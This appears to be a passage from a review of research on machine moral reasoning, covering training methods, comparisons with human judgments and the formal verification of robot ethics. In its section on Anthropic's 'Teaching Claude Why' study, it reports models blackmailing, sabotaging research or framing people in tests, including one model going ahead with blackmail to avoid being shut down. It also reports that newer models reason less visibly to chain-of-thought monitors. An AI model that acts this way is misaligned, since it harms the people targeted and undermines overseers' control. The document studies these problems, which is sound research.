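Leibo and colleagues describe how this could happen in people, using the example of a gun control supporter who looks at a table of crime figures. At first glance, the figures seem to show that a ban worked. The person calculates the ratios, finds that they point the other way, decides that the cities must have been too different to compare, and goes back to the first reading. Each step affects the next, so the reasoning is not just a justification made up afterwards, but the person's political identity determines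 which steps seem acceptable. In this example, longer reasoning makes the conclusion more biased. Dual-process theories that assume deliberation mainly corrects intuition have trouble explaining such cases.

The question is harder to study in newer models because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also weakens the parallel with intuition, because a strong model's immediate answer may result from several steps of inference inside the network. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

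### When the dilemma is a picture

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that accept both images and text judge moral dilemmas the same way when they are shown as pictures as when they are described in words. They wrote a program that draws each dilemma as a scene from a simple video game, with a description of the dilemma inside the picture.

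One experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. Each of six models faced the dilemmas in three forms. In the first, the model read a short text. In the second, it looked at a picture and decided directly. In the third, it described the picture, copied out the words in it, and then decided from its own description.

With text, most models became more likely to act as the number of lives saved went up. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted with a probability of about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, and about 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With pictures, its probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B changed even more, seldom acting when given text but almost always acting when given pictures, even if ten people would die to save one. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent.

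When models decided from their own descriptions, their answers were mostly close to those they gave for text, so the extra detail in the scene was not the main cause. The models could also read the words, since they copied them out with more than 95% accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that images activate something like intuition, which overrides more deliberate reasoning, but their results do not establish this. They measured choices, which could also vary little with the numbers because a model makes little use of a number it can read in the picture when asked. Such a failure of attention could occur whether the model answered quickly or slowly. The models that described the picture first also wrote text before deciding, so this condition differed from the picture condition in more than one way. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask for a chain of thought about the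 picture and see whether the numbers influenced the choices again.

Some of the reported damage might also be an improvement. When given pictures, models stopped ranking people by social characteristics. If a model had been favouring some races or professions when it read text, many people would want it to stop.

A robot whose model has passed a written test of moral judgment may behave differently when it sees the same situation. Having the robot describe the scene before it decides seems to help, although it can then overlook anything the description leaves out. The models in this study, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the best available in December 2026. The difference between the two Qwen models suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve.

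### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

A developer can train a model on correct verdicts alone, as Delphi's developers did, or on verdicts together with the reasons for them. A model trained only on verdicts may rely on superficial cues. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rejects an open call to shoot immigrants but accepts a suggestion to donate a boat so that they can go home. The second remark contains no offensive words, so a reader has to work out what it implies.

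To teach this, they trained small models on multi-step explanations. Each explanation names the actions that a reply mentions or implies, predicts their consequences, connects these to a moral value such as care or fairness, and gives a verdict. A last step uses this diagnosis to decide which part of the reply to change. For comparison, they trained some models on the same data without the reasoning and others with ordinary chains of thought. They tested all the models on different kinds of material, including questions that invite a stereotyped answer. The models trained on the detailed explanations were best at correcting problematic replies.

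However, the researchers produced the reasons in this training data by giving another language model the correct verdict and asking it to explain why it was correct. In Haidt's terms, the explanations were justifications after the fact. They seem to have been useful for training even though they played no part in producing the original verdicts, presumably because they drew attention to features that also matter in other cases.

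Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, made a similar comparison at Anthropic with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. They wanted to prevent misconduct like the blackmail that van Duijn and colleagues describe. In their tests, the model works towards a goal in a fictional company and gets a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across these three kinds of misconduct.

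| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

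The second row is surprising because the model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very like the test, yet its own behaviour improved only a little. The researchers got the better examples in the third row by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be honest, respect rules and leave important decisions to humans. These instructions made the responses more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation and less likely simply to ignore the opportunity for misconduct. The researchers removed the instructions before training.

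The advice in the last row is less like the test. A person asks how to handle a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to achieve something reasonable, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model does not face the dilemma itself or take any action. Training on this advice worked as well as training on the largest set of examples, with about 1/28 of the text, and the model also did better on a broader set of safety tests.

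Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their evidence supports this but does not completely isolate the effect of the reasons. Their extra instructions could have changed what the AI in the examples did as well as how it explained itself, even though the researchers removed any example in which it gave in to temptation. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step misconduct was 19%, but rewriting can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. A more revealing test would keep the actions and the advice the same and remove only the reasons.

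The researchers had turned extended thinking off, so the "reasoning" in these data was also the explanation that a user sees. Their results show that training on explained decisions improved behaviour, but not that a trained model behaves well because of the explanation it writes at the time. An untrained model's explanation gives some reason for caution. In one transcript, it acknowledged that using knowledge of an employee's affair could count as blackmail but gave this too little weight, calling it an ethical grey area and going ahead because being shut down would stop it from pursuing its goal.

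The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and few if any involved blackmail. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%. However, the models had not entirely adopted the constitution as their own, since they still gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?"

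Training a model on situations close to a test can mislead developers who rely on that test into thinking they have solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

Seven months after this work appeared, Lindsey, from the same company, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over better than others, in experiments on older models and on tests they could specify in advance. Lindsey was describing alignment training as a whole, after further incidents of unwanted behaviour. Training on reasons looks like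 the better method, but developers should not count on it to produce good conduct in untested situations.

### A slow system that teaches a fast one

If a model learns from reasoned examples, a developer could use one system to reason and another to act. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a conceptual design of this kind. A deliberative system constructs arguments from several moral traditions, rejects those that fall below a universal moral threshold, and weighs the rest based on the situation and local customs. It learns the threshold partly from cases where following a principle has indefensible results. The deliberative system then trains faster models to respond in real time without reproducing all of its reasoning.

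Yaacov's example is an elder-care robot whose patient, a man with severe cognitive impairment, is fighting off essential treatment. A robot that considered only consequences might sedate him, but respect for his autonomy counts against forcing him. The proposed answer draws on both views, and has the robot use the least sedation that will relieve his distress while gently guiding and reassuring him. Yaacov criticises MoralDM and similar programs for deciding each case from a single moral perspective, which would rule out a combined answer like this one.

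The division of labour suits a robot that has seconds to act, and it resembles how explicit norms become implicit in Leibo and colleagues' theory. But some things get lost when a fast model learns to copy the results of slow reasoning.

A fast model trained to imitate a teacher probably loses rare exceptions first. Suppose it agrees with the teacher in 98% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, and one case in a hundred is unusual. Overall agreement is then 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 97.6%. This figure is high even though the fast model disagrees with the teacher in two out of five unusual cases, where the teacher is most needed.

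The fast model may also reach the teacher's verdicts without relying on the facts that justify them. For example, the teacher might always keep the hospital robot out of isolation rooms because an unsterilised machine could infect the patient. If all these rooms have yellow signs, the fast model might learn to avoid yellow signs rather than the risk of infection. If the hospital then changed the colour of the signs or started sterilising its robots, the teacher could take the change into account as soon as it had the information, but the fast model would need new training.

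Some systems combine moral perspectives using weights learned from earlier cases. Yaacov objects that deliberation can change how one understands a situation, so that the old weights no longer apply. The same objection applies to a fast model trained by a deliberative one. Repetition also strengthens bad verdicts as readily as good ones. Leibo and colleagues argue that implicit norms are no more likely to move towards sound arguments than towards unsound ones, so the fast model would learn any mistake the deliberative model made often enough.

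Uncertainty is easier to preserve, because the teacher can pass on how strongly the arguments supported each option. If it passes on only the verdict "enter", the fast model cannot distinguish a clear case from one in which the arguments were almost equal. With the added information, the fast model could act by itself in clear cases and refer a case to the deliberative system or a nurse when its estimates for the options were close. It would still need to detect cases unlike any it was trained on, because a model can be confident about those too.

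Passing on the reasons as well might help the fast model to generalise, as it seems to have done for Claude, but it would not make the fast model's own explanations reliable. If a patient's family asked why the robot stayed outside the door, the fast model could write a fluent answer about infection when it had reacted to a yellow sign. The hospital could retrieve the teacher's original argument to learn why the robot was trained to avoid such rooms, but it would have to change the sign and see what the robot did to find out why it stayed outside this one.

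## Comparing a model's moral judgments with people's

Researchers compare a model's moral judgments with people's in three main ways, each stricter than the last. They test whether the model matches the average human verdict, predicts what particular people will choose in cases it has not seen, or reproduces characteristic patterns in human judgment, such as objecting more strongly to harm used as a means than to harm caused as a side effect.

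### Agreement with the average verdict

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 actions that people had already rated in psychological studies. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.95, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

A model can get a high correlation with people's ratings just by telling good actions from bad ones. Suppose half the actions in a test have ratings around +3 and the other half around −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. A model that can tell the two halves apart, but ranks the actions within each half at random, will get a correlation of 3² / (3² + 0.5²) = 0.97.

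Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, greatly changed the meaning of 30 of Dillion's scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions.

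| Original action | Reworded action | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | Running on the course to win it | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
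| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Each model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's on the original scenarios, but only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Some of this drop probably came from the scenarios themselves. People had considered every original action clearly good or clearly bad, but many of the reworded ones were so odd that people disagreed about them and their average ratings ended up near zero. Better evidence that GPT-4o-mini judges differently from people is that its ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people's. Some participants may have misread the changed words, which would have made people look more like the models than they really are.

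One of the four models, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments to predict human behaviour. It did no better here than ordinary Llama. Both changed their ratings by about 1.2 points on average, which was more than the two GPT models did but less than the 2.2 points by which people changed theirs.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models do not simulate human psychology, which is a broad claim to base on four models that were already dated by 2026. Their experiment does show that a model can match people's judgments almost perfectly on familiar cases and still give absurd answers to slightly different ones, as Delphi's users also found.

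### Predicting one person's choices

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to predict individual answers on the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. In each of 13 scenarios, a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor decides whether it should stay on course or swerve, which determines which characters die. The characters vary in age, sex, fitness and occupation. Some are animals, and some are crossing against a red light.

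The model describes each option by 18 features, such as how many of the survivors are young, female or doctors. A person's weight for a feature represents how much they value saving somebody who has it. The utility *u* of an option is the sum of each weight multiplied by the number of survivors with that feature, and the person swerves with probability

*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*u*(swerve) − *u*(stay)]))

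A few answers from one person are not enough to estimate 18 weights reliably, so the model treats each person as a member of a group, such as a country. The group's average weights represent its norms, the variances represent how much members disagree about each feature, and the covariances represent which weights tend to go together. The model is hierarchical because it estimates the individuals and the group together, and Bayesian because it combines prior expectations with new evidence.

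Suppose the group's weights for children average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's answers alone suggest a weight of 3, with a standard error of 1. The model averages the two figures, counting each in proportion to one over its squared uncertainty, which is 4 for the group and 1 for the person's answers. The combined estimate is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4, which is 0.4 above the group average. If weights for children and pregnant women have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the model also raises its estimate for pregnant women by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, even if the person has not seen a scenario with a pregnant woman.

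To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to the first eight choices of each person in samples of 4 to 128 people, then predicted each person's other five. The predictions became more accurate as the samples grew, even though the number of choices per person stayed the same. A version that treated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's choices to help predict another's. Two versions that gave everybody the same weights did improve, but they were less accurate than the model that let the weights differ between people.

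Eight choices can therefore reveal something about a person's values, at least within the Moral Machine. The five choices the model predicted involved the same kinds of character and the same failing car. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the weights also predict choices in other settings. The weights might not, since someone who would swerve to save a doctor may not want a hospital robot to serve doctors first.

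### Reproducing human patterns

A model can predict most choices and still miss a distinction that people consider important. None of the features that Kim and colleagues describe represents whether a death is a means of saving others. Their model would not distinguish dropping a man through a trapdoor to stop a trolley from diverting the trolley onto a track where he happens to be standing, because the same people live and die in both cases. If only 5 of 50 dilemmas depended on this distinction, the model could still agree with people on the other 45. Researchers could test for the distinction directly by comparing pairs of cases that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

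The model reproduced one human pattern that the researchers had not fitted it to. Among 1,727 visitors from the United States, choices took longer when the model predicted a probability of swerving near one half. This fits the earlier finding that people slow down when they feel torn.

Language models can also appear to exaggerate a human pattern. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave Greene's 60 scenarios to 30 people and ran each of two versions of GPT-3.5 on them 30 times. Like the people, both versions approved of harm less often in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case than in "impersonal" ones such as the switch case. The standardised difference was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for the older version and 12.11 for the newer one. This measure divides the gap in approval by the spread of the answers, so the same gap gives a figure ten times larger when the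 spread is a tenth as large. Because 30 runs of one model usually vary less than 30 people, the newer version's figure may reflect its uniformity as much as a greater aversion to personal harm.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing. In the first study, language models and 285 people in the United States answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. But when a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

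A second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no". As a result, a model could reverse its advice when the researchers reworded the question. Suppose a model is equally inclined to send the hospital robot into a room and to keep it out, but answers yes only 30% of the time to both "Should the robot enter?" and "Should the robot stay outside?" Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model favoured staying out. Averaging the 30% of answers that favour entering on the first question with the 70% that favour it on the second gives 50%, which correctly shows that the model has no preference.

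Models showed both biases again in everyday dilemmas from the website Reddit. Human participants showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers also changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that this makes earlier conclusions about how closely models match people unsound.

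### One kidney and two patients

Forcing people to choose an option hides the fact that they sometimes cannot decide. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave language models the dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies and, if a model refused to answer, asked it again to pick one of the options.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared the answers with those of people in earlier studies. The patients differed in characteristics such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one experiment, the options included flipping a coin. People chose the coin fairly often, but the models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more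 information" made little difference to how often the models avoided choosing a patient.

The models usually agreed with people when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect. In several contested cases, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. Some models seemed to rely on a single characteristic. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People generally prioritized age, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

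The models' answers were also more uniform than people's. Across 14 scenarios, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of choices for each model. This comparison is less informative than the coin flips because it compares many people with repeated runs of one model, and a single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would probably use one model repeatedly, so its answers would hide the disagreement among people.

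Scoring a model by its agreement with individual choices encourages this uniformity. If 70% of people choose patient A, a model that always chooses A agrees with a randomly selected person 70% of the time. A model that matches the population by choosing A 70% of the time agrees only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Developers who select models for agreement will therefore favour the first model, which never gives the minority's answer.

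The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of those people's later choices, up from 58% before training and about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the coin was an option, the trained models began to choose it, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped the coin. A model can thus choose the coin about as often as people do without mostly choosing it in the cases they find difficult.

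It is less clear that a robot should copy human indecision. In a university article also called *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may choose a coin flip to avoid responsibility for the decision. A designer might want the robot to refer close cases to a doctor, but the robot would then need to recognise close cases rather than avoid blame.

### The moral Turing test

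In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version in 2000, with the conversation limited to morality. It was attractive because nobody had to settle which moral theory was correct before testing the machine. But they realised that a judge might identify the machine because its answers were better than a person's. They therefore described a comparative version, in which the judge reads what the person and the machine did and decides which acted less morally.

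In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) first had 299 adults in the United States rate moral evaluations without knowing that some came from GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than people's. When asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, perhaps because GPT-4's answers seemed too good. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative test, which is based on ratings, but failed the original test, which is based on whether people can identify the source.

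Garcia and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, also measured both detection and approval. Each of 230 new participants read about 45 of the explanations that the 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models had given for their answers to Greene's scenarios. One group of 77 saw human answers mixed with the older model's, a group of 76 saw human answers mixed with the newer model's, and another 77 saw a rewritten set. Participants said whether a person or an AI had written each answer and whether they agreed with it, and they earned a small bonus for each correct identification.

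Participants identified the source of an answer correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. Overall, they did not prefer human answers. They agreed more with people about non-moral choices, such as when to buy a computer, and more with the models about personal moral dilemmas.

Participants, however, agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right about the source. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards other humans, but participants may also have attributed answers to an AI because they found them objectionable. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because participants judged the source for themselves. Researchers could separate them by labelling answers "human" or "AI" at random.

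### Is imitation the right standard?

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that a moral Turing test sets the wrong standard. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. It might also have to behave worse than it could in order to seem human. For example, a robot that can check forty patients at once might have to overlook some of them, as a tired nurse would.

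Garcia and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem of deception. The researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add spelling mistakes while keeping the same ideas. Participants then became worse at detecting the model's answers, and their accuracy fell below 60% for personal dilemmas. The model came closer to passing the test although its moral views had not improved.

Arnold and Scheutz want designers to aim for decisions that others can verify and hold to account. People should be able to inspect the system's reasoning, and that reasoning should reliably determine what the system does. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, is one way to check part of this.

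Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, agree with Arnold and Scheutz and add that the test measures how well a machine talks about morality, not how it acts. This objection applies to both recent experiments, in which participants only read answers. The blackmail that van Duijn and colleagues describe shows why the difference between talk and action matters. The objection applies less to Allen and colleagues' comparative version, in which judges would assess descriptions of actions.

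The best reply is to claim less for the test. *The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends it as a sufficiency test, meaning that passing would be enough to show that an AI can act morally, but failing would not show that it cannot. A machine could therefore fail because it was recognisably better than people and still be able to act morally. Bohn's view also partly resembles how people usually judge each other's morality, which is by what they say and do, without being able to inspect how they reached their decisions.

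This reply works only if the test is hard to pass by accident or deception. GPT-4o-mini would have passed a test made up of Schröder and colleagues' 30 original scenarios, yet it condemned a runner for staying on the course. Judges would need to invent new cases, ask follow-up questions and watch the machine over a long period. Even then, inspecting its reasoning could reveal a fault that had not yet affected its behaviour.

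Verification also cannot fully replace human judgment, because designers need a standard to verify the system against. Proving that the hospital robot always obeys its rule about closed doors would not show that the rule is a good one, and asking people about the robot's choices is one way to find out. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) similarly accepts that the moral Turing test might help align machines with our values, even if it cannot identify genuine moral agents. It uses Turing's principle of "fair play for machines" as a standard that does not depend on imitation. Under this principle, we should not demand perfection from machines while excusing the same mistakes in people.

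### Which people, and for what purpose?

A designer may want a robot to judge as people do, to follow a specification or to judge correctly. Comparing its judgments with people's gives direct evidence only about the first aim, and the designer still has to choose which people to use for the comparison. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that the moral preferences of 15 language models differed from both the general public's preferences and scholars' moral standards. Moving a model closer to one could move it further from the other.

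For the second aim, agreement matters only if the specification requires it. If people object to what a robot does when it follows its rules, that may be a reason to change the rules, but it is not evidence that the robot broke them.

When a designer is checking whether a model's moral judgments are correct, disagreement with people can be more informative than agreement. If nearly everyone who has understood a case condemns shaking a baby and the robot approves, the robot is almost certainly mistaken. Agreement would show little, because the case is very easy. In contested cases such as the kidney allocations, the majority view is weaker evidence because it may be biased. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that choosing which human biases a model should have, if any, is itself an ethical decision.

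## Testing whether each component does what it was designed to do

An agent can make the right choice without using the mechanism its designers built to produce it. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 small simulated worlds based on trolley problems for *MoralityGym*. An agent moves around a grid, pulls levers and pushes people while trying to reach a goal, and gets a score from 0 to 1 for following a ranked list of moral norms. In one world, an agent that had learned to avoid moral violations scored 0.996, while an agent that moved at random scored 0.955, presumably because it rarely pushed anyone.

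The scoring rule adds to the problem because it gives almost the same score to an agent that works out how to save two lives and one that does nothing. In Rosen and colleagues' main example, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever so that three other people die instead, or push one person into the trolley's path. The norm against harming anyone by pushing has a weight of 200, and the norm of keeping deaths low has a weight of 1, so the first norm always takes priority. An agent that does nothing follows the first norm perfectly and fails the second completely, so it scores 200/201, or 0.995. An agent that pulls the lever also follows the first norm perfectly and earns 0.4 on the second, for a total of 200.4/201, or 0.997. Rosen and colleagues also report a separate score for each norm, which is more informative.

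Many projects have done much less testing than this. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, reviewed nine moral agents built on cognitive architectures or similar designs. None of the studies used a standard benchmark, and at least four described no formal validation.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people wanted. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) does both for the rules of a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses to take medicine. The rules use the severity of the patient's condition and the patient's mental state to estimate the risk of physical harm. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk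 is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high.

For verification, Dyoub and Lisi broke the rules down into 12 simpler ones, searched them for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and duplicates, and found none. For validation, they compared the rules with a reference model based on medical experts' judgments, which also included the long-term effects of missing the medicine. Under the original rules, the robot would accept a refusal from somebody who was only mildly ill but would suffer badly later from missing the medicine. The experts wanted it to try again. Even after Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor, the rules failed one of two test cases. The support for trying again later was 0.64, but the experts expected it to be above 0.7.

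The reference model may be incomplete too, since validation is limited by the people and cases that the designers consult. Respect for autonomy is one of the duties in the dilemma, but neither the rules nor the reference model has an input for the patient's reasons for refusing. A patient who had thought carefully about the side effects would get the same response as one who was merely irritable, if their other ratings were the same.

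### Proving that a robot follows its rules

Formal verification can cover every situation that a model allows, rather than only a sample, as testing does. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues use model checking, in which a program checks every state that a model of the system can reach for violations of a stated property.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied formal verification to a "governor", a component that predicts the results of a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proved that an agent with a given ethical policy chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

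Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified the decision rules of a physical robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). The robot shared a small arena with a second robot, which stood in for a human, and two objects, one of them marked as dangerous. It followed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. If the stand-in was heading for danger, the robot generated three points where it could block its path, simulated going to each, and compared the results with those of its other options.

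The model checker received the decision rules, which software had translated from Python into Java, and the properties to prove. It received no sensor data. A stand-in for the outside world supplied possible answers to questions such as whether the human was close to danger and which of two tasks would leave the human safer. The checker then followed the rules through every combination of answers. The property for the first law was, in effect:

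always: if the robot chooses task 1, then task 2 is not safer for the human

Tasks that keep the human far enough from danger count as equally safe. The second property allows the robot to choose a task that obeys an order less well only if the alternative is less safe for the human. The third allows the robot to choose a task that puts itself in more danger only if the alternative obeys the order less well or is less safe for the human.

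With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They then ruled out impossible combinations of answers, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. This left about 1.7 million states, and each proof took roughly three days. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances can't produce such combinations, but the machine-checked proof doesn't include that argument.

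### What the proof leaves out

A proof of this kind shows that the robot chooses correctly given what it believes. If the hospital robot's microphone distorts a patient's cry so that it sounds like television, the robot can drive past the patient's door without violating any property in the proof.

The Asimov robot's beliefs depended on assumptions, including that people walk in straight lines towards an object and do not know which objects are dangerous. Its designers also chose the distances that counted as dangerous, and Bremner and colleagues point out that these thresholds are part of the robot's ethics. A robot with a high threshold for danger to itself would be more inclined to protect itself, but the same proof would apply. The proof also covers a translation of the rules, not the whole Python program. The researchers considered three tasks enough for the proof, but the robot compared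 five in the trials where it had to save the human. The rules probably work the same way for five tasks, but the model checker did not establish this.

The most important question these tests leave out is whether the rules are any good. Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, and they acknowledge that the laws give no answer when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Asking the people affected what they value would help, but Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that this is not enough to guarantee a correct system. They call for more systematic work on which ethical properties researchers should verify.

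*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm, designed to grasp space debris, that had to meet 20 formal requirements. When researchers deliberately introduced faults, software monitoring the running system detected them. Some requirements that the arm seemed to meet in simulation were beyond the physical hardware. Another team verified the neural networks that an underwater vehicle uses to interpret sonar, so formal methods can be applied to some parts of perception.

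*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned estimate of ethical risk with explicit rules. A proof about the rules would still depend on the learned estimate being right. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging a machine by adding up its departures from acceptable behaviour over time. This could catch a hospital robot that enters rooms a little too readily every night, even if no single visit seems serious. *Formal Raising* (2026) would repeat ethical verification throughout an AI's development. This makes sense for a robot that keeps learning, because a proof about its earlier rules may not apply after they change.

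### Changing one thing at a time

Formal verification works best on explicit rules. For learned values, attention or empathy, researchers usually have to change something and observe the effect.

The least invasive test changes only the situation. A minimal pair is two test cases that are alike except for one feature, so a difference in the robot's choices must come from that feature or from chance. The result counts against the design if the feature should matter but the choice stays the same, or if the feature should be irrelevant but the choice changes. Bremner and colleagues ran two trials in which the robot's goal was the dangerous object and the "human" stood still. The robot went to the safe object when the goal was its own, and to the dangerous one when the human had ordered it to go there.

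The robot also logged its reasoning. According to the log from the second trial, the robot chose its action based on the order before comparing the dangers to itself, as the ranking of the laws requires. The log is better evidence about the mechanism than the robot's movements alone, although each published result describes a single demonstration.

An ablation removes or disables one component of the robot. If the robot behaves as before in cases where that component should matter, the component may not be doing its job. The results in *MoralityGym* include an ablation of the training signal. The agent that scored 0.996 learned from a reward for reaching its goal minus a cost for moral violations. An agent that used the same learning method without the moral cost scored 0.192, so the moral cost affected behaviour. However, the first agent may have learned to keep away from people altogether,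 rather than learning the norms as people understand them.

Ablations can also mislead when more than one thing changes. Bremner and colleagues ran a rescue with and without an extra rule that favours arriving early at the meeting point. With the rule, the robot chose a point closer to the danger, where it would have longer to wait. But for that run they had also reduced the distance that counted as dangerous from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. Under the old distance, the robot had rejected that point as more dangerous for itself. The new distance made the point as acceptable as the one it had chosen before, so the extra rule could determine the choice. A third run, with the new distance but without the rule, would have separated the effects of the two changes.

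Researchers can use time limits to test a design that has both a fast and a slow process. They choose cases where the two processes should disagree, then limit how many steps the robot can compute before it must act. As the limit gets tighter, the robot's choices should move towards those of the fast process. If they don't move, or move the other way, the design has a problem. *MoralityGym* can apply this kind of time pressure by making the trolley faster.

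A deadline can also prevent the robot from taking in the situation, which is a different failure from having no time to reason about it. Teoh and colleagues' experiment on sharing money dealt with this by tracking what people looked at before they chose. Researchers could start a robot's deadline only after it has finished perceiving the scene.

### Recovering settings that the researchers already know

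Researchers often infer a robot's or a person's settings from their choices, so they also need to test the inference method. In a recovery test, they simulate choices by an agent with known settings and check whether the method recovers those settings from the simulated choices. If it doesn't, its estimates from real choices deserve little trust.

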